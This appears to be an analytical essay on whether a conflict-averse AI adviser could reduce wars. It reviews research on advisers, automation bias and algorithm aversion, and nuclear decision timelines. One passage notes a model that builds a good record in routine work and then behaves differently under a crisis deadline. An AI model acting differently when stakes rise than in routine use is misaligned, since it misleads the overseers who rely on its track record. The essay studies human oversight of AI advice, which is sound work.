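In laboratory guessing games, people tend to give too much weight to advice that fits a source's leaning and too little to advice that goes against it. A conflict-averse adviser might therefore sway a real leader somewhat more than the table suggests, and a hawk's rare call for restraint somewhat less.

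### Hawks, doves and their audiences

Human advisers can also influence a leader through the public. *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War* (Saunders, 2018) combines a survey experiment on advisers' signals to voters with a case study of the 2009 American escalation in Afghanistan. Saunders found that presidents have reason to bargain with the advisers whose support or opposition would most affect public opinion. This bargaining may keep the most damaging objections from the public.

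Saunders described the Afghan case again in Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), when launching a later book. Barack Obama announced the troop increase with his national security team in the front row, although its members had disagreed widely. Saunders argues that bargaining between presidents and their advisers tilts American decisions towards force, even though officials are not all warlike. Democratic presidents fear looking weak, so they appoint hawks and then have to listen to them. Hawkish presidents can win over doves more easily, often by promising to seek authorisation from Congress or the United Nations.

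Saunders uses John Bolton, a well-known hawk who often appears on television, to show the value of advice that goes against an adviser's reputation. A Democratic president who wanted to stay out of a war would gain a lot if Bolton publicly agreed, but would have to offer far more to get his support than to get a dove's.

An AI adviser has no career and asks for no concessions, so a leader can get its support without giving anything up. But human advisers get much of their power over presidents from being able to resign, brief journalists or go on television, and an AI adviser can't do any of these. If its advice leaked, few voters would be shocked that a system known for recommending restraint had done so.

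Advisers also seem to influence decisions through what they say in private. In American foreign policy meetings during the Cold War, hawks and doves stressed different considerations, and decisions towards adversaries were tougher when hawks did more of the talking. Presidents presumably knew which advisers were hawks, so this pattern suggests they did not discount the advice completely. Part of the pattern may arise because presidents who already wanted to be tough listened more to hawks.

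The most detailed experimental evidence is about leaders rather than advisers. In April and May 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) told 1,200 Americans about a fictional President Richards who faced a tense dispute with China in 2027. They randomly described Richards as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents learned that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and the other half learned that he had kept the existing policy.

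The peace gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points when Richards was a dove and by 12 when he was a hawk. If respondents then learned that China had taken advantage of the gesture, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove more. If they learned that China had responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk and still penalised the dove. They came to see the hawk as a moderate and, applying the same reasoning as Calvert, were more confident that his gesture served the national interest. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) reports the same advantage for hawks from a series of such experiments.

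The hawk's advantage may be limited to domestic politics. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that hawks who make peace gestures may face disadvantages abroad that offset their advantage at home. *To Agree or Not to Agree*, an article in *International Security*, notes that research on the subject has concentrated on leaders who answer to voters, while most international rivalries involve at least one leader who does not.

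If the advantage is real, a conflict-averse adviser would be most useful to a hawkish leader, because voters would forgive that leader for taking its advice, but a hawkish leader is also the least likely to take it.

### Advice that does not depend on trust

Some help is useful no matter who provides it. If the adviser suggests that B keep the ridge while A gets the farmland and a payment, A's diplomats can judge the terms for themselves, and B can accept or refuse them.

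A good settlement also raises the amount of evidence the leader needs before fighting. The bar of 0.15 came from weighing a loss of 85 if A holds back when force is needed against a loss of 15 if A fights unnecessarily. If the new settlement protects A enough to reduce the 85 to 45, the bar rises to 15/60, or 0.25. The conflict-averse adviser's usual recommendation of restraint, which lowers the chance to 0.21, is then enough to prevent the use of force.

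Searching for settlements is therefore probably the most valuable thing a conflict-averse adviser could do. When current models could reject the nuclear benchmark's fixed options, some proposed conditional cooperation instead. The benchmark didn't test whether officials would find these proposals any good. The leader's staff would have to check the figure of 45 themselves, since a conflict-averse adviser may overrate its own alternative.

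An adviser could also explain how the crisis looks to the opponent. International relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue for this in a brief included in Erskine's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. They want AI to strengthen what they call "security dilemma sensibility", an openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause that fear.

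Suppose A's leader put the chance that force was needed at 0.125. Then B fortified the district. The leader thought this was three times as likely if B planned to advance as if B was merely frightened, and so raised the chance to 0.30. The adviser points out that A held a large military exercise nearby the week before, so a frightened B would have been just as likely to dig in. The leader can check when the exercise took place without having to trust an adviser known to favor restraint. If the leader accepts the argument, the fortifications are no longer evidence of B's plans. The chance returns to 0.125, below the bar for using force, and the leader holds back.

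Wheeler and Holmes rely on thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials, to show how an AI could help a leader in a crisis. The thought experiments do not show whether current systems understand an opponent well enough to do so. In Payne's simulations, for example, GPT-5.2 tended to predict milder moves than its opponents made. A leader who relied on such forecasts could mistake an attack for nervousness. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that heavy reliance on AI could weaken the personal trust that leaders build face to face.

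An AI could also question a group's shared assumptions. For the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked technology and regional experts to work through a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The AI became "just another voice", which the experts did not trust automatically.

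Chivvis and Kavanagh think an assistant could break up groupthink by arguing against the preferred plan or raising options nobody had considered. They warn that it could also make groupthink worse. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Intelligence analysts might hesitate to challenge it, and the pressure to agree could sideline even the most experienced experts. The exercise was a discussion with no comparison group, so it is better evidence of what experienced people would ask than of whether an AI would change their decisions.

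A dissenting voice may be of some use in Washington. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) draws on more than 50 interviews and a survey of nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals about China. Participants' views varied noticeably, but many perceived "hawkflation" or groupthink. An AI has no promotion to lose, so it could raise doubts that officials keep to themselves, and officials could then discuss those doubts without having raised them. This would probably work less well once everyone knew that the AI objected to every use of force, because they would come to treat its objection as routine.

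It also matters which agency the AI represents. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that a system will often reflect the biases of the agency that builds it, and that the agencies with the most money will have the best systems. A leader could easily receive conflict-averse advice from the foreign ministry's system and opposing advice from a more capable one at the defence ministry.

### The dilemma between influence and acceptability

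A wary government can tolerate the conflict-averse adviser in the table because the leader ignores its advice. The objection applies again once the adviser has influence. If the leader mistook it for a neutral adviser and always followed its advice, A would avoid 686 of the 700 unnecessary uses of force but would fail to fight in 180 of the 300 crises that required force. By the leader's own priorities, the average loss would be 15.5 per crisis, compared with 10.5 without any adviser.

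An opponent who noticed this obedience could also demand more, as in the earlier bargaining example, where low offers benefited the opponent once the leader followed the adviser more than 56 per cent of the time. Malis (2024) treats foreign policy appointments as something opponents examine for signs of a leader's resolve. A leader who publicly installed a dovish AI could likewise look weak before it gave any advice.

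A weaker leaning towards restraint makes the dilemma less severe. Suppose an adviser recommends force in 65 per cent of the crises that need it and 9 per cent of those that don't. When it advises restraint, the chance that force is needed falls to 0.14, just under the leader's threshold of 0.15, so the leader follows the advice. This avoids 637 unnecessary uses of force, compared with 560 for the neutral adviser. But the leader also holds back in 105 crises that needed force, and the average loss is 9.9, which is better than with no adviser but worse than with a neutral one. If the adviser leaned slightly more towards restraint, the chance would stay above 0.15 and the adviser would lose all its influence over this leader.

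A more complete solution is to show the leader the adviser's estimate of the chance that force is needed, as well as its recommendation. Suppose the original conflict-averse adviser reads the same intelligence as the neutral adviser and differs only in requiring stronger proof before it recommends force. Then, of the 866 crises in which it recommends restraint, the neutral adviser would also recommend restraint in 620, where the chance that force is needed is 0.10, and would recommend force in the other 246, where the chance is 0.49. A leader who sees the estimate can tell these groups apart and hold back only in the 620.

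A state has little reason to fear accurate estimates, but this leader uses the adviser's knowledge and ignores its leaning towards restraint. The adviser would prevent wars that result from misjudgement, but not a war that the leader would still choose knowing all the facts. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend when applied to the adviser's knowledge and proposals than to its reluctance to fight.

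The adviser would also have to give honest estimates even while its recommendations favoured peace. Crawford and Sobel's model explains why an adviser trying to get its way would not do this. A language model might do so, and a ministry could check by comparing its forecasts with the outcomes of past crises that were not in its training data.

For the leader with a bar of 0.15, pairing the conflict-averse adviser with the hawkish one prevents 274 unnecessary uses of force, assuming the two make their mistakes independently. That is slightly fewer than the hawkish adviser prevents alone and less than half as many as the neutral adviser prevents, though the pairing might seem fairer than relying on either and a government could defend it more easily. In about 28 per cent of crises both recommend restraint, and the chance that force is needed falls to 0.01. In about 13 per cent both recommend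 force, and the chance rises to 0.93. In the remaining 60 per cent or so they disagree, and the chance stays at 0.30 because their leanings are equal and opposite, so this leader fights, as before.

The conflict-averse adviser is more useful in the pair when the leader is reluctant to fight. A leader with a bar of 0.40 would hold back without any advice. If the leader had only a hawkish adviser, each recommendation of force would raise the chance that force is necessary to 0.41. The leader would then fight in 714 crises out of 1,000, and 420 of those wars would be unnecessary. With both advisers, the leader would fight only in the 126 crises where both recommended force, and about 8 of those wars would be unnecessary.

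Real models would not make independent mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and would probably receive the same intelligence. Their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Consulting two advisers can also make one of them less truthful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to stop consulting the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias keeps growing, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser. A ministry with two AI advisers could reduce this problem by running them separately and telling neither about the other.

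## Automation bias and distrust of algorithms

The fifth premise is that humans would really decide. A leader with the final say can lose it in practice through automation bias, by approving whatever the adviser recommends. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which the leader rejects good advice because a machine produced it. That leader still decides, but the state gains nothing from the adviser.

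### How people come to trust a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they act on its wrong advice. Suppose A's adviser watches B's army but misses two divisions moving up to the frontier. A's staff make an error of omission if they have the satellite pictures but don't look at them because no alert came. A's leader makes an error of commission if he or she accepts 40 because the adviser says B will never concede more, despite an intercepted cable showing that B would concede 55.

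A more accurate machine can make people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Effort probably explains part of this. If each recommendation takes half an hour to check and one in ten is wrong, an officer finds a mistake every five hours of checking on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding a mistake takes 50 hours, and many officers will have stopped checking by then.

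The more accurate adviser may still be safer overall. Suppose the less accurate one makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and staff catch 80, while the more accurate one makes 10 and staff catch only 2. Staff would then miss 20 mistakes with the less accurate adviser and 8 with the more accurate one. The danger is that an adviser builds a good record in routine work and then behaves differently in a crisis, much as GPT-5.2 did when Payne's games had a deadline. A ministry that had used such a model for years in trade disputes would have had good reason to stop checking it.

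Algorithm aversion has other causes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research showing that people distrust a machine more after it has failed, even if it is normally reliable, and grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. People who are highly confident in their own ability also tend to reject a machine's advice without good reason. A head of government deciding whether to go to war faces very high stakes and is usually self-confident.

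In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the American Patriot missile helped cause two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an error in an automated decision aid set off a chain of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it. The operators were partly following their organisation's habits, so it would be unfair to blame only their personal trust in the machine.

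In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected its identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. The case is only a rough example of algorithm aversion, because the crew were under extreme stress, which could have caused the mistake even if they did not distrust computers.

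Both cases ended in too much force. The Vincennes case is closer to the proposal, because the machine's output was a reason to hold fire and the humans overrode it. Neither case shows people failing to respond to a real attack because of a machine's output, which is what a government would fear from a conflict-averse adviser.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

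In each round, participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was as likely to be wrong as right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Some of them may have been correcting a mistake, so this is not a rate of automation bias. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own judgement.

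Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more suggestible. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to other subjects in which beginners become overconfident before they learn enough to see the limits of what they know. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

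Participants switched most often for a human analyst when the text described the adviser as well tested, but more often for an AI when it described the adviser as still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25.

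| Measure | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Changed their answer, as a share of rounds with advice | 23 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Mean switching rate across types of advice | 11.6 per cent | 6.5 per cent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
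| Coded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1 per cent | 44.4 per cent |

The first switching rate covers every round in which a participant received advice. Kahn and colleagues do not state what the second rate is a share of. For the public, the second rate is 12.1 per cent for AI advice and 11.1 per cent for human advice. These add up to the 23 per cent in the first measure, so each may be a share of all rounds with advice, whether from an AI or a human. By either measure, the cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public.

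The cadets also responded more to how well tested the adviser was than the public did. By the second measure, the cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easy rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These percentages include the rounds in which the AI was right, which were about half of the total. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it in 18.2 per cent of rounds and the cadets in 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI.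 The cadets' greater skill at the task therefore does not seem to explain the whole difference.

The figures for rejecting right advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. They describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals (1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets) roughly equal the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. The figures therefore seem to include people who had the right answer from the start, saw the AI agree and kept it. If they don't, a rate of 45 per cent would mean that participants rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, because the AI was right only about half the time. The paper's finding that aversion was much more common than bias depends on this count and may be wrong.

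The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But trust in an AI's advice might depend on it, and they accept that the spread of AI tools since 2022 helps explain why the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets were also mostly men, all came from one American institution, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Military training may have made the cadets harder to mislead, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from these other differences.

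The design also allows a rough estimate of the deference rate. The advice was right or wrong at random and there were only two possible answers, so it should have contradicted the participant about half the time. If people switched only when contradicted, the public deferred in about 46 per cent of disagreements and the cadets in about 28 per cent. The true rates are probably lower, since some people may have switched after the adviser agreed with them. In the earlier bargaining example, B would gamble on a low offer only if the deference rate were above 5/9 (about 56 per cent), and both estimates are below that.

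### Approving strikes on an AI's recommendation

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, came closer to real military work by using a detailed replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

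Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI system, but the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

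Participants in this experiment were reluctant to kill on a machine's advice, perhaps because people demand more of a machine as the stakes rise. If so, they would be just as slow to accept its advice against a war. Or perhaps they were uneasy about killing civilians, and doubts about the machine gave them a reason to refuse. In that case, they might readily accept a machine's advice to hold back. Researchers could test these explanations by having the AI recommend against a strike that an officer was inclined to approve.

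Early reports from Gaza pointed towards automation bias instead. They described operators who had only seconds to decide on each target produced by Lavender, an Israeli AI system for finding suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required. If they are right, an officer could distrust a system and still approve its targets to comply with the rules. An experiment on individual attitudes would not detect this. A head of government is freer to ignore such rules, but the staff who prepare the options may not be.

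People who can see a situation for themselves may ignore AI input. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because people were confident enough in their own senses. The Centre warns against assuming that the same would happen in a real battle, but the paper suggests that some fears about battlefield AI are premature and some hopes may be unfounded. A leader deciding on war cannot directly see what an opponent intends, and so may rely more on the adviser.

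### Decisions that have no right answer

Researchers can tell whether a participant identifying aircraft relied on a machine too much or too little because each aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and somebody can eventually find out which. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study showing that human-AI teams frequently do worse than the AI alone, because people follow its advice when their own judgment would have been better. But it notes that research on over-reliance has mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers.

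Deciding whether A should accept an offer of 40 takes judgment as well as prediction, whereas identifying an aircraft tests only prediction. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) defines prediction as inferring missing data and judgment as deciding how much each outcome is worth. A's 0.6 chance of winning is a prediction. The cost of 15 that A assigns to war is mostly a judgment, because it depends on how A's leader weighs soldiers' lives against territory. The paper adds that machines might replace people on well-defined problems with plentiful data, but that such problems are rare in war.

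Even the prediction is hard to check. If A fights and loses, its chance of winning may still have been 0.6. If A accepts 40 and the peace holds, nobody learns whether B would have conceded more. The judgment about the cost of war cannot be checked at all, so there is no measure of accuracy to compare with the leader's trust. If the adviser persuades A's leader to count that cost as 35, nobody can tell whether the leader gave in to automation bias or thought harder about the dead.

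The feedback that a leader does get could be misleading. Each time A follows advice to hold back and no attack comes, the adviser looks right, even if A gave away more than it had to. Trust could build up for years. If B then attacked after the adviser had recommended restraint, the failure would be public and terrible, and the leader might never listen to the adviser again. A single failure could therefore move a leader from automation bias to algorithm aversion, even though the adviser had not changed.

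The best evidence on questions without a right answer comes from a small experiment with American cadets. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, with three compromises in between.

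Each cadet chose once without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets moved towards that option. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive (49 and 48 per cent). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting the civilians even though more soldiers would die. Of the 30 cadets who had moved, 28 moved again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice.

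These cadets changed their answers more readily than the West Point cadets did with aircraft. Some had chosen the recommended option from the start and could not move towards it, so among those who disagreed with the adviser, more than 48 per cent shifted. But they often moved only part of the way. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they were asked again or because they thought the researchers expected it.

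The second shift is as important as the first for a conflict-averse adviser. If most of the people an adviser persuades will change their minds again when they hear the opposite advice, its influence could depend on whether it is the last to advise the leader. A foreign ministry's AI might persuade the leader to accept an offer in the morning, and a general might talk the leader out of it that afternoon.

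No experiment published in 2026 appears to have given leaders or senior officers an AI's advice on whether to threaten or fight and then measured whether they followed it. The closest study is *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers are much closer to strategic decisions than cadets are. Lushenko varied the features of a hypothetical AI system and asked how much the officers would trust it in strategic deliberations. They trusted it more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left some control to humans and was under international oversight.

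A conflict-averse adviser that leaves the final decision to a human would have at least two of those features. But the survey measured officers' stated trust, and people can say they trust a system and then ignore it. Touchent's nuclear crisis has the opposite gap, since it includes an AI adviser but no human to receive its advice.

### When the advice leans towards restraint

Automation bias and algorithm aversion have very different consequences when an adviser is biased in one direction, whereas a ministry using an ordinary decision-support system can treat them simply as two kinds of error.

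| Adviser's recommendation | If the leader trusts it too much | If the leader trusts it too little |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | A holds back when it needs force, or settles for too little | A fights a war that good advice could have prevented |
| Force | A fights unnecessarily, reassured that even a reluctant adviser agreed | A holds back when it needs force |

A conflict-averse adviser recommends restraint most of the time, so the first row matters more. Automation bias would lead A to use too little force, while algorithm aversion would lead A to act as it would have without the adviser.

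The earlier example of 1,000 crises illustrates the size of these effects. The leader in that example did best to ignore the conflict-averse adviser. Suppose the leader instead follows the adviser's recommendations of restraint 28 per cent of the time, the upper estimate for the West Point cadets. The leader then avoids about 192 unnecessary uses of force but holds back in about 50 crises that needed force. The average loss, measured by the leader's own priorities, rises from 10.5 to 11.9. At 46 per cent, the figure for the public, the leader avoids 316 unnecessary uses of force but holds back in 83 crises that needed it, and the average loss is 12.8.

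Automation bias would thus give the adviser an influence that a fully rational leader would not give it. Someone who cared only about preventing wars might welcome that influence, but the proposal cannot rely on it. The fourth premise, that the advice would change decisions, would be true only because the fifth was partly false. A government that discovered the pattern would also have good reason to remove the adviser.

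With the neutral adviser from the same example, the main concern is aversion. A leader who always follows its advice has an average loss of 7.2, compared with about 8.9 for one who rejects half of its recommendations of restraint. The more an adviser is biased toward restraint, the more a ministry should worry about leaders trusting it too much.

How people assign blame could affect which mistake is more common. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action with the same results. A leader might therefore feel safer following a machine's advice to wait than its advice to strike. *Robots in the moral loop* cites a 2016 study by Malle and colleagues which found that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. After a disaster, the public might forgive a president who held back and blame the AI that had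 recommended it. A leader who expected the AI to be blamed would have another reason to follow its advice without examining it.

### Training, explanations and deciding first

Training is the most obvious remedy. All West Point cadets learn the basics of working with AI, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short briefing for ministers could be worse than leaving them wary, since people with some background in AI switched their answers more readily than people with almost none. This is only tentative evidence, because their experiment did not include any training.

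Training also seems to affect bias and aversion separately. The cadets were better than the public at resisting incorrect advice but no better at accepting correct advice, though the paper's measure of the latter is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a military may need different methods to address each problem.

Explanations mostly make people more willing to accept advice. This helped in *Black Box Warfare*, where the initial problem was aversion. If the problem is automation bias, explanations can make it worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that they can lead people to accept more recommendations, even wrong ones. It also describes five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone.

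This favours explanations based on facts that a leader's staff can check quickly, such as the date of A's military exercise in the earlier example. If the adviser says that war would cost A 35 because it would likely damage the economy over ten years, checking that figure could take as long as making a new estimate. A leader might then accept it because the explanation sounded thorough.

Another approach is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff may have to complete a checklist or name an alternative diagnosis before proceeding. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

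*AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three methods of this kind failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Predicting whether a person will turn violent is closer to judging an opponent's intentions than recognising an aircraft is, so such methods may also fail when an AI gives advice in a crisis.

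Leaders might also refuse to use these methods. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that, in earlier research, people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Few officials could require a president to fill in a form before opening the AI's report, as they could with a junior analyst.

Both aircraft experiments and *Robots in the moral loop* had participants give their own answer before they saw the advice. This is one of the better remedies for automation bias, so the studies measured how often people follow advice with that remedy in place. A leader who reads the adviser's recommendation before forming a view could easily be more swayed by it than the participants were.

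Even if recording a judgment first does not make leaders more independent, it lets the government measure its own deference rate. If A's leader writes down a lowest acceptable offer of 45, reads the adviser's case for 25 and then settles on 30, the staff can see how far the adviser moved the decision. After a few dozen disputes, they would know whether the leader was still really making the final decision or had started to approve whatever the adviser recommended. They would have to guard the record as carefully as a war plan, because B's spies would want it just as much.

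## Human decisions under time pressure in a crisis

Recording a judgement before reading the adviser's takes time, and the fifth premise has to hold even when a leader has very little time. A report of incoming missiles may leave a president a few minutes to decide, while the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted nearly two weeks. A human could have the final say in both cases, but would have far less chance to use it well with only minutes to decide.

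### A thirty-minute budget

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The American government keeps the option of launching its own land-based missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them. As Lewis explains in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the president alone can order a launch, needs nobody's agreement, and cannot call the missiles back if the alarm proves false.

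Published figures give a rough timeline for those 30 minutes. A declassified 1975 RAND study estimated that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). For the missiles to get there within the 30 minutes, the president has to decide by about minute 23. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, took eight minutes to assess a false alarm in November 1979, according to the National Security Archive. The president's briefing may last less than a minute, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017).

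| Minutes after launch | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Sensors detect the missiles | Assumption |
| 2–10 | Officers assess whether the attack is real | Eight minutes in November 1979 |
| 10–13 | Officers reach the president and connect senior advisers | Assumption |
| 13–14 | Officers brief the president | A minute or less |
| 14–23 | The president decides | The time left over |
| 23–30 | The order goes out, crews launch and the missiles climb | About seven minutes |

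Nine minutes is near the high end of the published estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the president fewer than ten minutes, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, cites a maximum of twelve. Lewis thinks a president would have two or three minutes at best, because confirming the attack takes so much of the flight time. If the assessment in the table took six minutes longer, the president would have three minutes.

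A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could leave no time to decide how to respond. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, that radar had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom wrote that the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". If the missile had been real, it would have landed before an eight-minute assessment was finished.

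An AI adviser could help during the assessment, when officers could check its reading of the radar tracks against the raw data. It could also give the president a recommendation during the nine minutes. If the recommendation took a minute to read, the president could ask what it was based on, hear the defence secretary disagree and ask another question. With only three minutes, the president could read it and say yes or no, but would have little chance to check whether it was right. Once the president has confirmed the order with the right codes, nobody has the authority to stop the launch, so later advice is useless.

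The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, already has a role much like the one the proposal gives to AI. The chairman is the president's main military adviser and would join the call about a launch, but is not in the chain of command for it (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The president can ignore the chairman, but will usually have known him for months and have some idea of how good his judgement is.

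A president would need similar experience with an AI adviser before a crisis. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, recommends exercises for senior advisers and a handbook for nuclear crises. Nobody could work out in nine minutes how often an AI adviser wrongly dismisses an attack, but a president could learn this from exercises that included the AI.

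### A crisis lasting days

Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. When a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October, Kennedy did not order the retaliation planned for such a case. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day.

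A leader with that much time could read an AI's recommendation in the morning, have analysts check it against photographs overnight and reject it the next day. The leader could also hear from people who disagreed with the recommendation, and change course more than once. In a crisis like this, a human could really make the decision, which is hard to do in nine minutes.

Chambers and colleagues also describe decisions that a government must make within hours or a few days. For example, if an opponent used a small number of nuclear weapons in a regional war, the United States would have no fixed deadline for a response, but delay could allow further strikes, give the opponent time to reinforce its positions and weaken allied support. Officials would have time to question an AI's advice, though perhaps not to investigate everything it was based on.

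### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes an account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. According to Gates, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken by his military assistant, William Odom, and told that about 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He decided to wait for a call confirming the launch and the targets.

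Brzezinski was preparing to call Carter when he heard that other warning systems had detected nothing, according to UPI (2019). UPI blames an officer who loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. The accounts also differ on the number of missiles, which the Archive elsewhere puts at 1,400. The alarm is well documented, but the details of the call are uncertain because Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him.

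Brzezinski's doubt was useful because it left time for a second source to contradict the first. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983, relied more on his own judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) fears that automation bias could make a future officer in Petrov's position less likely to suspect an error, or that a military that fully trusted its AI could remove the watch officer altogether.

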